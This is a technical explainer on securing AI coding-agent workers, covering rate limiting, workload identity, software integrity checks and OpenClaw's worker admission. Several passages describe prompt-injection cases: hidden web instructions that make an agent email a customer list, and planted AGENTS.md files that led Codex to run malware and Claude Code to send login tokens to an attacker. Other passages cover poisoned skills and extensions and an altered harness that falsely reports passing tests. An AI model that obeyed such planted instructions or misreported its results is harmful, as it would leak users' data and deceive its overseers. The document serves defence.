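Their program, HiveMind, sits between the agents and the provider. It limits how many calls can be in progress at once and adjusts that limit, $c$, with a rule borrowed from internet congestion control:

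$$c_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \min(C_{\max},\; c_t + 0.5) & \text{if replies arrive quickly enough} \\ \max(C_{\min},\; 0.5\,c_t) & \text{if replies are slow or a call fails} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the limit is at its maximum of 10, HiveMind's default for OpenAI, when the provider reports an overload. HiveMind cuts the limit to 5. The calls already in progress can finish, but no new one starts until fewer than five remain. Once replies arrive quickly again, the limit rises by 0.5 with each update and is back at 10 after ten updates. Because each failure halves the limit, three failures in a row would take it from 10 to 1.25, and recovery would need 18 updates.

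HiveMind also retries failed calls after a delay, so the agent just waits longer. The delay doubles with each attempt and includes a random part so that the agents don't all retry at once. If at least half of the recent calls fail, HiveMind stops sending calls for ten seconds and then tries one.

The researchers tested HiveMind mainly on a program that imitates a provider. With five agents, none failed with or without HiveMind. In six tests with 10 to 50 agents, 73% to 100% of the agents failed without HiveMind and 0% to 18% failed with it. The agents that didn't fail took longer with HiveMind because it made them wait for capacity.

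To find out which parts mattered, the researchers switched some off in a re-creation of the 11-agent incident. Without retries, seven of the 11 agents failed. With only the limit on simultaneous calls, nine failed. Without the rising and falling limit, one failed.

That last result is weak evidence about the rule, because a difference of one agent could be due to chance. The full version of HiveMind lost two of the 11 agents in the main test of this scenario but none when the researchers reran it for this comparison. The benefit of retrying failed calls is much clearer, but the simulated agents gave up at the first error, and the researchers didn't compare HiveMind with agents that retry on their own. In tests with two real model servers on local machines, no agent failed with or without HiveMind. The researchers didn't test it under load with a commercial provider.

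### Splitting work among accounts

If a provider gives every account an equal share, a tenant can get more by opening more accounts. None of these researchers studied this directly, but it follows from how the schedulers divide capacity. With ten busy accounts, each gets 10%. If one tenant opens four more and keeps them all busy, it gets five of 14 shares, or about 36%. VTC stops a new account from claiming capacity for the time before it joined, but the account still gets a full share from then on. Limits on requests per minute have the same weakness. Under Duru, the tenant could get more by splitting one task into several sessions, without opening new accounts.

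The tenant might lose some cached work if the provider keeps a separate cache for each account to prevent leaks. But most reuse happens within a session, so a tenant that kept each session on one account would mainly lose the reuse of instructions shared across sessions.

A provider could treat all accounts that belong to one organisation as a single client, if it can establish who is behind each one. It could also base each client's share on what the client pays. Sheng and colleagues describe a weighted version of VTC, in which a client with twice the weight gets twice the service. If weights are proportional to fees, splitting one account into five that each pay a fifth of the original fee doesn't change the total share. Lee and colleagues list Google and AWS among the providers that already offer faster service at a priority level and discounts to customers who accept delays.

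The opposite problem arises when many people share one account. If a company sends all its employees' calls through one OpenClaw gateway with one set of credentials, a provider that divides capacity by account gives the whole company one share, which the gateway then has to divide among the employees. OpenClaw's lanes limit the number of active turns, but one turn may use 100 times as many tokens as another. When the harness runs on a worker, its model calls pass through the gateway, so the gateway could count each employee's tokens.

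## How a worker proves its identity

An OpenClaw gateway sends each worker a session's files and a GitHub token, and relays the worker's model calls at the owner's expense. It therefore has to verify that the worker is a machine it rented and not a stranger's computer. The simplest check is a password that all the workers share. But anyone who copies the password can join from anywhere, and the gateway can't distinguish the impostor from the real workers. If one worker in a fleet of 1,000 leaks the password, the operator has to replace it on all 1,000.

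Many agent systems still rely on secrets of this kind. Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026) describes agents that log in with a fixed name and secret, and tools that sometimes rely on shared tokens with broad access. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US standards institute, points out that a service accepts such a token from anyone who presents it. People also leave tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs, which a coding agent may well read while working.

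A worker can instead hold a private key and never send it to anyone. To identify itself, it signs data sent by the gateway, and the gateway checks the signature with the matching public key. Someone who records the exchange can't reuse the signature, because the gateway sends different data each time. The gateway still needs evidence that the key belongs to a particular worker, and platforms differ mainly in where that evidence comes from.

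### Machine, process, session and person

Suppose Alice asks an agent to fix a failing test. Her request involves four identities, each lasting a different length of time and needing a different source of evidence.

| Identity | In this example | Who can confirm it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | A rented server | The cloud provider | Until the lease ends |
| Process | The harness running on that server | The server's operating system | Until the program exits |
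| Agent session | The work on Alice's test | The gateway | Perhaps days, across several machines |
| Person | Alice | Her company's login system | As long as she has an account |

The cloud provider can confirm that the server belongs to Alice's company but can't identify which program on it is calling. The operating system can identify the harness but has no record of who asked for the work.

Confusing these identities can create a security hole even when every credential is genuine. Okutomi (2026), in *A Verifier-Side Acceptance Profile for Channel-Bound Agent Identity and Authorization*, calls this "context diversion". For example, a token for one task might arrive over an authenticated connection that belongs to another task, or one agent might pass for another on the same machine. Okutomi proposes checking that the connection, agent, task and requested action all belong together. The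 service must take the expected values from its own policy, because an attacker can control what the caller sends.

### How SPIFFE and SPIRE identify a process

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard for giving running software a name and a signed document that proves it. SPIRE is a program that implements the standard. A central SPIRE server signs the documents, and a local program on each machine hands them out. (SPIRE calls the local program an agent, but it has nothing to do with AI.) SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* follows the process on a server rented from Amazon. For an agent's harness, it would work like this:

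1. The operator registers the harness with the SPIRE server. The entry contains the harness's name and the properties that a process must have to receive it, such as a user account, a file path or a Kubernetes service account (the account under which containers run).
2. The local program starts, obtains a document from Amazon that identifies the machine, and passes it to the SPIRE server.
3. The server checks the document with Amazon and can look up further details, such as the machine's tags. It then gives the local program an identity document of its own.
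4. The server sends the local program only the entries that apply to this machine. The local program creates keys for them, the server signs the matching certificates, and the local program stores the results.
5. When the harness asks for its identity, the local program gets the harness's process number from the operating system, looks up its properties and compares them with the entries. If they match, it hands over the certificate.

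The harness therefore needs no password to get its first certificate. It can then use the certificate to open mutual TLS connections, in which both sides prove their identity.

The certificates expire quickly. Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) describes a demonstration in which they last one hour and renew automatically. If the operator removes the harness's entry, the harness should receive no new certificate, and the old one expires within the hour. A thief who copies the certificate and its key can use them for an hour at most, but a thief who still controls the machine may be able to collect each new certificate.

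Each step depends on someone or something that the operator has to trust:

| Step | What the operator must trust |
|---|---|
| Registering the process | Everyone who can edit the entries |
| Identifying the machine | Amazon, and the certificates placed on the machine in advance so that it can recognise the SPIRE server |
| Identifying the process | The machine's operating system and the local SPIRE program; on Kubernetes, also the program that manages the machine's containers |
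| Issuing the certificate | The SPIRE server and whoever holds its signing key |
| Renewing it or letting it lapse | The SPIRE server, and the services that receive the certificate, which have to check its expiry date |

An attacker who takes over the machine's kernel can make any process look like any other and collect every identity that the server allows on that machine. The attacker can't collect other identities, because the server never sends their entries to that machine. If a machine runs containers for 50 tenants, one kernel bug can expose the identities of all 50, whereas a machine that serves one session exposes far fewer.

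An attacker may be able to get the harness's certificate without a kernel bug. If the operator registers the harness only by its user account, every command the agent runs under that account also matches its registration entry. A prompt injection could then have the agent run a command that requests the certificate. Running the agent's commands under a different account, without access to the local SPIRE program, would prevent this.

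### Enrolling with a one-time credential

SPIRE's check on the machine works best when a platform can confirm which machine is calling, as Amazon can for its own servers. No platform can do this for a spare computer in an office. For such machines, SPIRE offers a join token, a secret that the SPIRE server generates and the operator gives to the new machine. The token expires as soon as the machine uses it.

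OpenClaw enrols cloud workers in a similar way. The gateway creates a setup credential for one environment, which is the gateway's lasting record of a leased machine. The worker presents the credential and proves that it holds a private key. The gateway then saves the worker's public key and marks the setup as complete in a single operation, so a crash can't leave one done without the other.

Recording the key lets the worker retry successfully with the same key if the gateway's reply gets lost. A different machine with a copy of the credential has a different key, so the gateway refuses its request. The gateway also revokes the credential if the setup times out or someone closes it before a machine enrolls.

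The credential is most vulnerable before the real worker uses it. A thief who copies it and connects first can enrol a different machine, which might then receive the session's files. The real worker's attempt to enrol would then fail, and an operator might notice, but perhaps too late to protect the files.

An operator who accepts a machine document from Amazon relies on Amazon to identify the server that is calling. A setup credential is weaker in this respect, because the operator relies on the hosting provider to deliver it to the right machine and on nobody else reading it first. But it works with any provider that can pass a secret to a new machine, which is a considerable advantage for a program that people run on many kinds of hardware. An operator could also require both, so that a copied credential would be useless on a machine outside the company's cloud account.

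### One identity for many agents

A process identity can cover more than one agent. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) defines a workload as software that runs for a specific purpose and may have several running instances. Many Kubernetes systems base SPIFFE identities on service accounts, so all copies of a service under one account get the same identity.

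Giving every copy the same identity is convenient for a web service whose copies are interchangeable. *Agent Identity and Access Management*, a blog post by the networking company Solo.io, argues that agents are different because each copy builds up its own history. In its invented example, a company runs four copies of a trading agent, and one starts buying cryptocurrency at 3 a.m. The purchases are within its permissions, but an auditor can't tell from the certificate which copy made them. Solo.io proposes giving each copy its own name, with an ending such as `instance/001` or `instance/002`.

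The company could also find the responsible copy in ordinary logs, if each copy recorded its own number. Separate identities matter more when the company wants to give one copy different permissions or shut it out without affecting the other three. However, Solo.io acknowledges that administrators can't easily write rules for names that the platform generates while it runs. A rule could apply to every name with the same beginning, while the logs kept the full name.

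Numbering the copies doesn't help when one worker serves many sessions in turn. The Agent Substrate demonstration had about 31 sessions per worker. Even if every worker had a unique certificate, a database that recorded only the certificate couldn't distinguish between sessions on the same worker. And when a session moved to another worker, the database would record a new identity for the same work.

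According to DataRobot's *What a first-class agent identity actually is*, an agent doesn't need a separate identity if each agent has exactly one workload, an authoritative registry lists all the agents, and the identity survives restarts and moves. The workload's identity can then serve as the agent's. DataRobot, which sells agent software, thinks these conditions often fail because agents are short-lived, move between workloads and start sub-agents that have no workload of their own. It names Microsoft's Entra Agent ID and Amazon's AgentCore as products that keep an agent's identity separate from the machine the agent runs on.

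OpenClaw's cloud workers come close to meeting these conditions. Each serves one session, and the gateway keeps the list. But an idle session can resume on a replacement machine with a different key, so a session can outlast its machine's identity. The gateway has to link the session to its new machine itself, using a separate credential each time it sends a session to a worker. For a fleet like this, a machine identity plus a good record of sessions seems sufficient. A platform that shares workers among sessions has a much stronger reason to give each session an identity that outside services can check.

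Sub-agents are harder to identify because they may use the credentials of the agent that started them, and every request then appears to come from the parent. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, discussed this problem in July 2026. Karthik Rampalli proposed recording each step of the delegation. Another participant asked how agents could share a credential if using it requires a private key, and a third suggested that existing methods could prevent the sharing.

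A private key helps prove a sub-agent's identity if each sub-agent runs in its own sandbox. If they all run inside one harness process, they can all use the same key. Even with separate keys, as Okutomi notes, whoever creates an agent may keep access to its key, so a valid signature doesn't rule out the creator acting in the agent's place.

### Adding the user's authority

A harness's certificate doesn't say whose request the harness is working on. If the harness can read every department's documents, any employee could use an agent to read files that they can't open themselves. Token exchange, which the standard RFC 8693 defines, lets the harness swap the user's login token for a new one that names both the user and the agent. Red Hat demonstrates it with Keycloak, an open-source login server:

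1. Alice logs in, and Keycloak gives her a token.
2. She chooses an agent called `summarizer-tech`, and her request goes to the service that runs it.
3. A proxy in front of that service intercepts the request and sends Alice's token to Keycloak. Keycloak returns a new signed token that names Alice and the agent.
4. The agent's service asks the document service for a file and presents the new token along with its own SPIFFE certificate.
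5. The document service learns from the certificate which service is calling and from the token whose request it is. It then asks a policy engine whether to release the file.

The policy engine allows access only to documents that both Alice and the agent may read. In the demonstration, Alice has access to engineering and finance documents, and another agent, `reviewer-ops`, has access to engineering and admin documents. When she uses that agent, it can read only the engineering documents. A new agent can read nothing until an administrator adds it to the policy, even if its name suggests broad access, as `summarizer-everything` does.

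Someone who steals only the token can't use it, because the document service also requires a certificate. An attacker who takes over the agent's service has both, and could misuse Alice's token until it expires. Giving tokens short lifetimes and narrow permissions limits the damage.

Red Hat's example token lists the agent as the subject and Alice as the actor, which is a problem for anyone who copies the design. In RFC 8693, the subject is the person and the actor is whoever is working for them, so a service that followed the standard would treat Alice as working for the agent.

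Long sessions are also difficult because the agent may need access to the user's data when the user isn't available to log in again. At the July meeting of the IETF group, Paul Carlton presented a way to give software such access without the usual long-lived renewal tokens. Several participants thought the problem belonged to the group that maintains OAuth, the common standard for letting one program act on a user's behalf.

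Many outside services, including GitHub, Slack and Amazon's file storage, also can't accept these tokens because each checks access in its own way. Red Hat calls this the "last mile" problem. OpenClaw's workers reach GitHub through a shared account, so GitHub is likely to record the same account for every push, whoever started the session. To trace a push to Alice, a company would have to check the gateway's records.

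### Where the standards stood in late 2026

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), the IETF's main proposal on agent identity, was still a draft. It describes how to apply existing standards, including OAuth and the IETF's work on workload identity (WIMSE), to agents. The WIMSE group has adopted the draft, and by 9 September 2026 it had replaced the original with a version under the group's name.

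Kasselman and colleagues define no new protocols. In IDPro's *Assembly Required*, one of them explains why: "we don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap." According to SecureW2's *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates*, the first version of their document, from March, treated agents as workloads, gave each one exactly one identifier and called fixed API keys "an antipattern for agent identity".

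Not everyone in the group accepts that agents are workloads. At the July meeting, one participant opposed the draft at that stage because it conflated the definitions of "agent" and "workload". Another asked whether an agent that has only a name and a password counts as a workload at all. Several others, including an OpenAI representative, supported the draft. A separate draft, *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents*, proposes independent identities for agents.

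The underlying documents were also unfinished. The group's format for workload credentials was in its last round of comments in July, and its editors hoped to complete it before the next meeting, in San Francisco. An operator can start now with SPIFFE and OAuth, which companies already run at scale, but the rules for agents will probably change.

In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), NIST asked companies for comments on a possible project. Its questions included whether an agent's identity should last for one task or stay fixed, and whether it should be tied to particular hardware. NIST listed SPIFFE and SPIRE as one way to identify agents. The project would focus on agents inside companies and leave out agents from untrusted outside sources, at least at first.

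The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to the listing for a November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). By mid-November, the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offered a summary of the comments but still invited more. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the page's new term for AI.) NIST had not yet published a draft project description, and its planned practical guide would come after that.

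Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) was already available, but it is one company's advice, not a standard. It applies the principle that a system should verify every request and assume that an attacker is already inside. It recommends cryptographic identities and separate permissions for each task, and sorts its measures into three levels. ForkLog reports that even the first level calls for short-lived tokens and a unique identity for each running copy of an agent. This is stricter than giving all copies the same service account, but Kasselman and colleagues' approach could support it if each copy counted as a separate agent.

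### Genuine agents that do harm

Suppose Alice's agent reads a web page with hidden instructions and follows them, emailing a customer list to a stranger. Every identity check still passes, because the machine is genuine, the harness matches its entry, and Alice started the session and is allowed to read the list. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't by itself establish which actions an agent is authorised to take. Anthropic goes further, saying traditional access controls won't stop an agent from misusing permissions it legitimately has.

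Identity still helps in such a case. If the agent's permissions cover only the test it was asked to fix, it can't read the customer list, and if the session's name is in the logs, an investigator knows where to start. But the record may be incomplete. Okutomi's proposal requires a service to state, each time it accepts an identity, that acceptance doesn't prove the action was correct or successful, or that the audit record is complete.

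An agent can prove its identity and still publish altered information. Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) describes a system in which each agent publishes a description of its skills and address, and signs it with its SPIRE key so that other agents can check where it came from. If an attacker changes the description while the company is building the software, the agent signs the false version and the check passes.

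The harness has the same weakness. If its SPIRE entry lists only a user account and a file path, anyone who can replace the program at that path can give the replacement the harness's identity. To detect the change, the platform also has to check the program itself.

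## Checking the software a worker runs

A gateway can confirm that it rented a machine and still send a session to the wrong software. The machine's harness may be incompatible with the gateway or out of date, perhaps because the machine started from an old snapshot. In OpenClaw, for example, some commands need a decision from the gateway, and the worker checks that decision again just before it runs the command. A harness that predates this second check would not perform it.

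Someone may also have altered the harness. On 29 October 2026, the marketplace for the Cursor editor offered a tampered copy of the extension that adds Claude Code. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that the added code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, while the rest of the extension looked normal. The code added the attacker's key to the computer's list of keys allowed to log in and opened a connection the attacker could use to get back in. It also sent the attacker the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like passwords or tokens.

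The extension was available for about 11 hours, and Cursor estimated that it affected no more than 5,000 users. The attacker probably gained a working login from fewer of them, because the planted key works only if the computer accepts remote logins. On most Mac and Windows computers, the extension lacked the administrator rights to turn remote logins on.

According to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), the tampered copies had version numbers 2.1.312 and 2.1.313, and an Anthropic employee said the copies on the company's own channels were safe. Comparing the file with Anthropic's own copy would have exposed the change, but checking the computer, the user or the version number would not have.

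### OpenClaw's worker bundle

Cryptographic hashes make that comparison quick. OpenClaw uses SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The same bytes always give the same hash, but changing one letter gives a completely different one. The hash of `hello` starts with `2cf24dba`, and the hash of `Hello` starts with `185f8db3`. To make a malicious file with a particular hash, an attacker would have to try about $2^{256}$ files, which no computer can do.

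The expected hash has to come from a source the attacker doesn't control. In OpenClaw, that source is the gateway. The gateway prepares the worker's software package, called a **worker bundle**, and computes its hash. OpenClaw's *Worker setup and bundle installation* and related pages describe these steps:

1. The gateway packs its own running build. The package leaves out the gateway's settings, credentials and session history.
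2. The new machine downloads a first archive, which contains the program that connects it to the gateway. It checks the archive's size and hash before installing it.
3. After the machine enrols, this program installs the worker bundle, which contains the harness. If the machine's disk image already has a matching bundle, the program checks and reuses that copy.
4. The harness connects with a credential that names the bundle's hash. The gateway refuses it if the bundle or the protocol features don't match.
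5. On later installation requests, the program scans the installed files again and repairs any that have changed.

Requiring an exact build match is stricter than comparing version numbers, because two different builds can have the same number. OpenClaw's *setup and bundle installation* gives the example of a build that includes a developer's uncommitted changes. OpenClaw's ordinary version check also made an exception for machines that connected through an encrypted tunnel, so its July plan called for a separate check of each worker's exact build. Exact matching also makes development easier, because developers can add a field to the messages between the gateway and the worker without supporting older workers.

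The drawback is that every change to the bundle makes existing workers out of date, even if the new build behaves the same. In September, OpenClaw released idle workers after an update and rented replacements when users sent their next messages. If the update interrupted a turn, the session failed and the user had to dispatch it again.

According to OpenClaw's *Cloud worker troubleshooting*, by October the gateway installed the new bundle on the existing machine and kept the session's files and packages. Messages that arrived during installation waited until it finished, and interrupted turns resumed through the normal recovery process. An operator with many workers may still want to update less often, but delaying a security fix is also risky.

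### Hashes, signatures, provenance and attestation

A matching hash shows only that a worker received the bytes the gateway expected. It doesn't show who approved them, how they were built or whether the machine is running them, each of which needs different evidence.

| Evidence | What it supports | An attack it stops | An attack it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | These are the expected bytes | Altering the bundle during download | Adding malicious code before the gateway computes the hash |
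| Signature | The holder of this key approved the bytes | Putting a fake release on a download server | Signing a fake release with a stolen key |
| Provenance | This process built the bytes from this source | Publishing from a stolen account, outside the project's build system | Taking over the build system |
| Remote attestation | This machine is running the bytes now | Reporting the correct hash while running an altered harness | Exploiting a bug in the correct harness after it starts |

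A program that requests software by its hash also has to check that the files it receives match that hash. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a September 2026 flaw called Plugin4Shell, which affected Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Marketplaces tied each plugin to a reviewed version by its Git hash. The agents requested that version but never checked that the files they received matched it.

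Developers can sign software with a private key, but the signature covers only the signed file, so attackers can still misuse a genuine program. ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows* describes fake add-ons for coding agents that started a properly signed updater for the text editor Notepad++. The attackers had put an altered library next to the updater, and Windows loaded it. By 26 November 2026, researchers had found this malware in 487 public repositories. A signature also stays valid on old releases, including those with known security flaws.

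Provenance is a signed record of how a package was built. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for such records and for securing the systems that produce them. Many projects sign the records through Sigstore, a public service that issues certificates that last only minutes. A build job gets a certificate by proving its identity with a short-lived token, so the project has no permanent signing key to steal.

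If the project behind an OpenClaw memory plugin had published provenance, an installer that required it could have refused the malicious versions released in September 2026. SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer* reports that the attacker apparently used a real developer's account to publish the three versions. They lacked the source reference that the project's normal build process adds.

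In another attack, the malicious packages had valid provenance. SLSA (2026) reports that on 11 May attackers compromised 84 files across 42 packages from TanStack, which makes tools for web developers. The malware then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. The attackers had stolen a build job's token from memory and used it to get genuine Sigstore signatures. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*, the security company StepSecurity points out that provenance shows which pipeline built a package but not whether the pipeline was working properly. SLSA adds that this build platform didn't meet the isolation requirements of the framework's third level, although several reports had said the packages did. Anyone relying on provenance therefore has to examine the build platform as well as the signature.

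Remote attestation gives a distant service evidence of what a machine is running. The IETF's RFC 9334 divides the process among three roles. An *attester*, here the worker, produces evidence. A *verifier* compares the evidence with expected values, and a *relying party*, here the gateway, uses the result to decide whether to trust the worker.

The evidence often comes from a security chip. As the machine starts, each program computes the hash $h$ of the next one before running it, and the chip updates a register $R$:

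$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, h)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins the two values. Software can add to the register but can't set it to a chosen value, so a malicious program can't erase the record of its own start. The chip signs the register together with a new random number from the gateway, so a worker can't reuse an old answer.

The chain of hashes has to include the harness, because if it stops at the operating system, an altered harness produces the same evidence as the correct one. Even then, the register doesn't change if an attacker takes over the harness in memory after it starts.

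### Workers that lie about their software

A compromised worker can send the expected hash while running different software. A check that relied only on the worker's own report would catch mistakes and outdated software but not an attacker who controls the machine.

In OpenClaw, a separate program checks the bundle's files and starts the harness, so the gateway doesn't depend on the harness's report alone. If an agent edits the harness's files between turns, a later scan can find and repair the change. But the checking program runs on the same machine, so an attacker who controls the operating system could replace it or show it clean files. An agent's commands might also be able to alter the program if they run under the same user account.

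The gateway needs evidence from something the attacker doesn't control, such as the hardware or the cloud provider. When OpenClaw's gateway checks whether a rented Amazon machine has cloud credentials, it uses Amazon's records and rejects the machine if they are inconclusive. But those records don't show which build of OpenClaw the machine is running.

An attacker arguably gains little by making a worker misreport its software, since a cloud worker serves one session and normally holds no model credentials. This argument is stronger when a prompt injection takes control during a session, because the attacker can already reach the session's files and GitHub token without altering the harness, and an earlier attestation wouldn't have prevented the attack. Attestation is more useful if someone compromised the machine before the session arrived, for example through a poisoned disk image, because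 the gateway could then refuse the machine before sending it any files or tokens.

A false harness can also ignore the rules it should enforce. The gateway can block its own tools, such as web search, but the harness restricts the tools that run on the worker and makes the final check before an approved command runs. An altered harness could skip those steps, or report that tests passed when they had failed.

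The reply is therefore convincing for a short task on a public project without a GitHub token, but much weaker for a paired device with several sessions or a worker whose token can write to many repositories. Hardware attestation seems most worth the extra work in the latter two cases.

### What enters after the check

The hash of the first archive doesn't cover all the code that the program on the machine uses, because the machine also downloads packages from npm, the public library of JavaScript code. The gateway sends a lock file that fixes which versions to install, but if that file is missing or the locked installation fails, OpenClaw installs the packages without it and logs a warning. Two machines with the same archive could then have different packages, and one might install a newly published malicious release. The program that checks the worker bundle depends on these packages, so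 a malicious one could undermine that check too.

OpenClaw also needs Node.js, the program that runs its code. OpenClaw verifies the hash of any copy it downloads for a Linux worker, but it keeps a supported version that is already on the disk image. An altered copy of Node.js could run the correct bundle and still behave maliciously.

Agents also load **skills**, which are written instructions for particular tasks, sometimes with scripts. OpenClaw puts a hash of each skill's name, source and verified content in the skill's file path on the worker, so changed content gets a new path. If the integrity check fails, OpenClaw rejects the turn. It also rejects links to files outside the skill. Edits made on the gateway apply only to later turns.

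Keeping a skill at the digest of a clean version protects users if a later version turns malicious. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that attackers copied existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, although a download doesn't mean the malicious code ran.

A skill's digest can't cover instructions that the skill tells the agent to fetch from the web. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes a June 2026 demonstration in which a security company published a skill that passed every marketplace check, then changed the content behind a link in it. The skill's text didn't change, so its digest would have stayed the same. Restricting the worker's network access could block the link.

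According to OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol handshake*, a connected machine can also publish skills, which the gateway offers to agents until that machine disconnects. A compromised machine might use these skills to influence other sessions, so an administrator who doesn't need the feature should turn it off.

Plugins carry more risk because they can run code on the gateway. Before version 2026.4.8, OpenClaw didn't verify the integrity of downloaded plugin archives, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-42428 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. OpenClaw's later documentation describes checking downloads from ClawHub, its public registry, against a digest, but this check wouldn't help if the registry's copy were malicious. The malicious memory plugin ran whenever the gateway started, and it exposed users' prompts. Checking the worker's software can't detect such an attack,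 because the gateway also supplies the hash that the worker has to match.

The repository can contain harmful instructions too. Coding agents read a file called `AGENTS.md` for guidance on a project, and OpenClaw's workers load it from the session's files. *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports on tests in which the company Forever Security planted an `AGENTS.md` that looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. When someone opened Codex in the folder with that file and gave it any task, it ran the malware in more than 90% of attempts. Codex also changed settings for the whole computer, so later sessions in other projects ran the attacker's command.

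The company's researchers wrote a different file that instructed Claude Code to send its model requests through the attacker's server. Claude Code followed the instruction about half the time. These requests contained the user's login token, and the researchers used a captured token to take over the account.

On a cloud worker that runs a single session, changed settings disappear with the machine, but the instruction file remains in the repository. The next worker can load it and still pass every check of its software bundle.

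## Admitting a worker and keeping one owner per session

Before the gateway sends a session to a machine with the right software, it must determine which session the machine may serve and with which tools. It also needs a way to take the session back if the machine stops responding. **Worker admission** is the check a worker must pass before it may receive a session, and OpenClaw repeats parts of this check on every later call.

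### From credential to connection

Each time OpenClaw's gateway dispatches a session to a worker, it creates a new credential and stores only the credential's hash. When the worker presents the credential, the gateway hashes it and compares the result with the stored value. Someone who copies the gateway's database therefore gets no credential they could use to log in as a worker. Each credential covers one assignment and is separate from the key that a machine registers when it enrols, which identifies the machine.

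A program on the machine then starts the worker and gives it a single launch message. OpenClaw's worker documentation lists its main contents:

- the gateway's address and the credential
- the identity of the worker bundle and the protocol features it needs
- the one session and the one turn that the worker may run
- the **owner epoch**, a number that rises each time the session gets a new owner
- the exact names of the tools that the worker may run locally during this turn

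The worker reads this message from its standard input and doesn't accept the credential as a command-line argument, which other programs on the same machine can often see. The message also carries the session's history and can be up to 25 MiB. If the history is too long, the gateway removes the oldest complete turns. If the newest part still doesn't fit, the turn fails before the worker receives anything.

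The worker then connects to the gateway, which admits it only if everything matches:

| What must match | Example of a worker that fails |
|---|---|
| The credential and its expiry date | A program that found an expired credential in an old backup |
| The leased machine's record on the gateway | A different machine with a copied credential |
| The bundle's hash and the protocol features | A machine that still has last week's build |
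| The session and the owner epoch | A worker that returns after the session has moved |
| The list of tools | A worker whose launch message names an unknown tool or the same tool twice |

When a caller has a bad credential or the wrong machine record, the gateway returns only the error `admission-rejected` and records the reason in its logs, so an attacker can't learn which part was wrong. The gateway also applies the same limit on login attempts to workers as to other clients.

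A leased machine can run several turns one after another, but each turn gets a new launch message, a new connection and a new list of tools.

### Two minutes to connect

If the worker can't get through, it retries for up to 120 seconds, with growing, partly random delays like HiveMind's. Only a successful heartbeat, a regular message that shows the worker is still running, restarts the 120 seconds; a brief successful admission doesn't.

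OpenClaw doesn't give a reason for this rule, but it helps when the network is faulty. Suppose a proxy lets each connection through and cuts it a second later. If every admission reset the limit, the worker could keep reconnecting indefinitely, and the user would see a turn that neither progressed nor failed. Under OpenClaw's rule, the worker stops retrying after two minutes unless a connection lasts long enough for a heartbeat.

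The final error includes the number of attempts the worker made and how the last one failed. `connect failed` means the connection never opened, so the operator should check the network and the encryption settings. `no hello within deadline` means the connection opened but the gateway didn't finish admitting the worker.

### From SSH tunnels to outbound connections

In the July 2026 plan, the gateway logged in to the worker over SSH, the standard protocol for remote command lines, and opened a tunnel through which the worker could reach the gateway. OpenClaw's developers liked that a worker needed only an SSH server. Files and model traffic used separate connections, so a large file transfer couldn't delay the model's replies.

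But the gateway could use only machines that accept incoming connections, which excludes many computers behind home routers or company firewalls. Workers now connect out to the gateway over an encrypted WebSocket, which stays open and carries messages both ways. An October page still listed the SSH route as an alternative. The gateway now needs an address that workers can reach. Strangers may be able to reach it too, so the limit on login attempts and the uninformative errors are more important.

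The admission check changed less. OpenClaw's July documentation already required the credential, bundle, session and epoch to match, and the list of tools in the launch message came later.

### What an admitted worker may do

An admitted worker can use only a short list of calls. OpenClaw's handshake documentation names five:

- `worker.heartbeat` shows that the worker is still running.
- `worker.transcript.commit` adds messages to the session's history.
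- `worker.live-event` sends partial text and tool progress to the user's screen.
- `worker.inference.start` begins a model call.
- `worker.inference.cancel` stops one.

OpenClaw's security documentation describes two more features, which let a worker use the gateway's tools and ask for approval of a command. The worker can use them only if its build supports the same version as the gateway.

OpenClaw's developers wrote a separate protocol for workers because the ordinary device protocol lets a connected phone or computer send events that start new agent runs. A hijacked worker using that protocol could have started agents on the gateway. The gateway now selects the worker protocol based on the address the caller uses, before it reads any message.

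That protection covers the worker process but may not cover the whole machine. In the current design, a rented machine also has an ordinary device connection, which installs the bundle and starts the worker. If the agent's commands can read that connection's private key, they might be able to make calls that the worker protocol excludes. An operator can reduce this risk by limiting what the gateway lets these devices do.

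The worker has little choice even in the calls it is permitted to make. To call a model, it names the one the gateway assigned, and the gateway supplies the provider's address and the credentials. The July plan explains that a worker able to supply its own model settings might direct the call to an attacker's server.

The gateway rechecks the worker's ownership of the session and the credential's expiry on every call. If an administrator moves the session at 10:05, a worker that connected at 10:00 can't keep using its open connection. The same applies to tools that run on the gateway, such as web search. Permission to use them is limited to one run on one worker, and the worker can't name another session as the source of the request.

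A worker can't assign a session to itself or to another worker. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could ask for a confidential session and receive its files. An agent can still request a child session, but OpenClaw's gateway creates it in a separate copy of the project and chooses the machine.

### When a worker goes silent

Suppose worker A stops responding mid-turn. It may have crashed, or it may have lost its network connection and still be running. The gateway can't tell which, so starting a replacement risks leaving the session with two workers.

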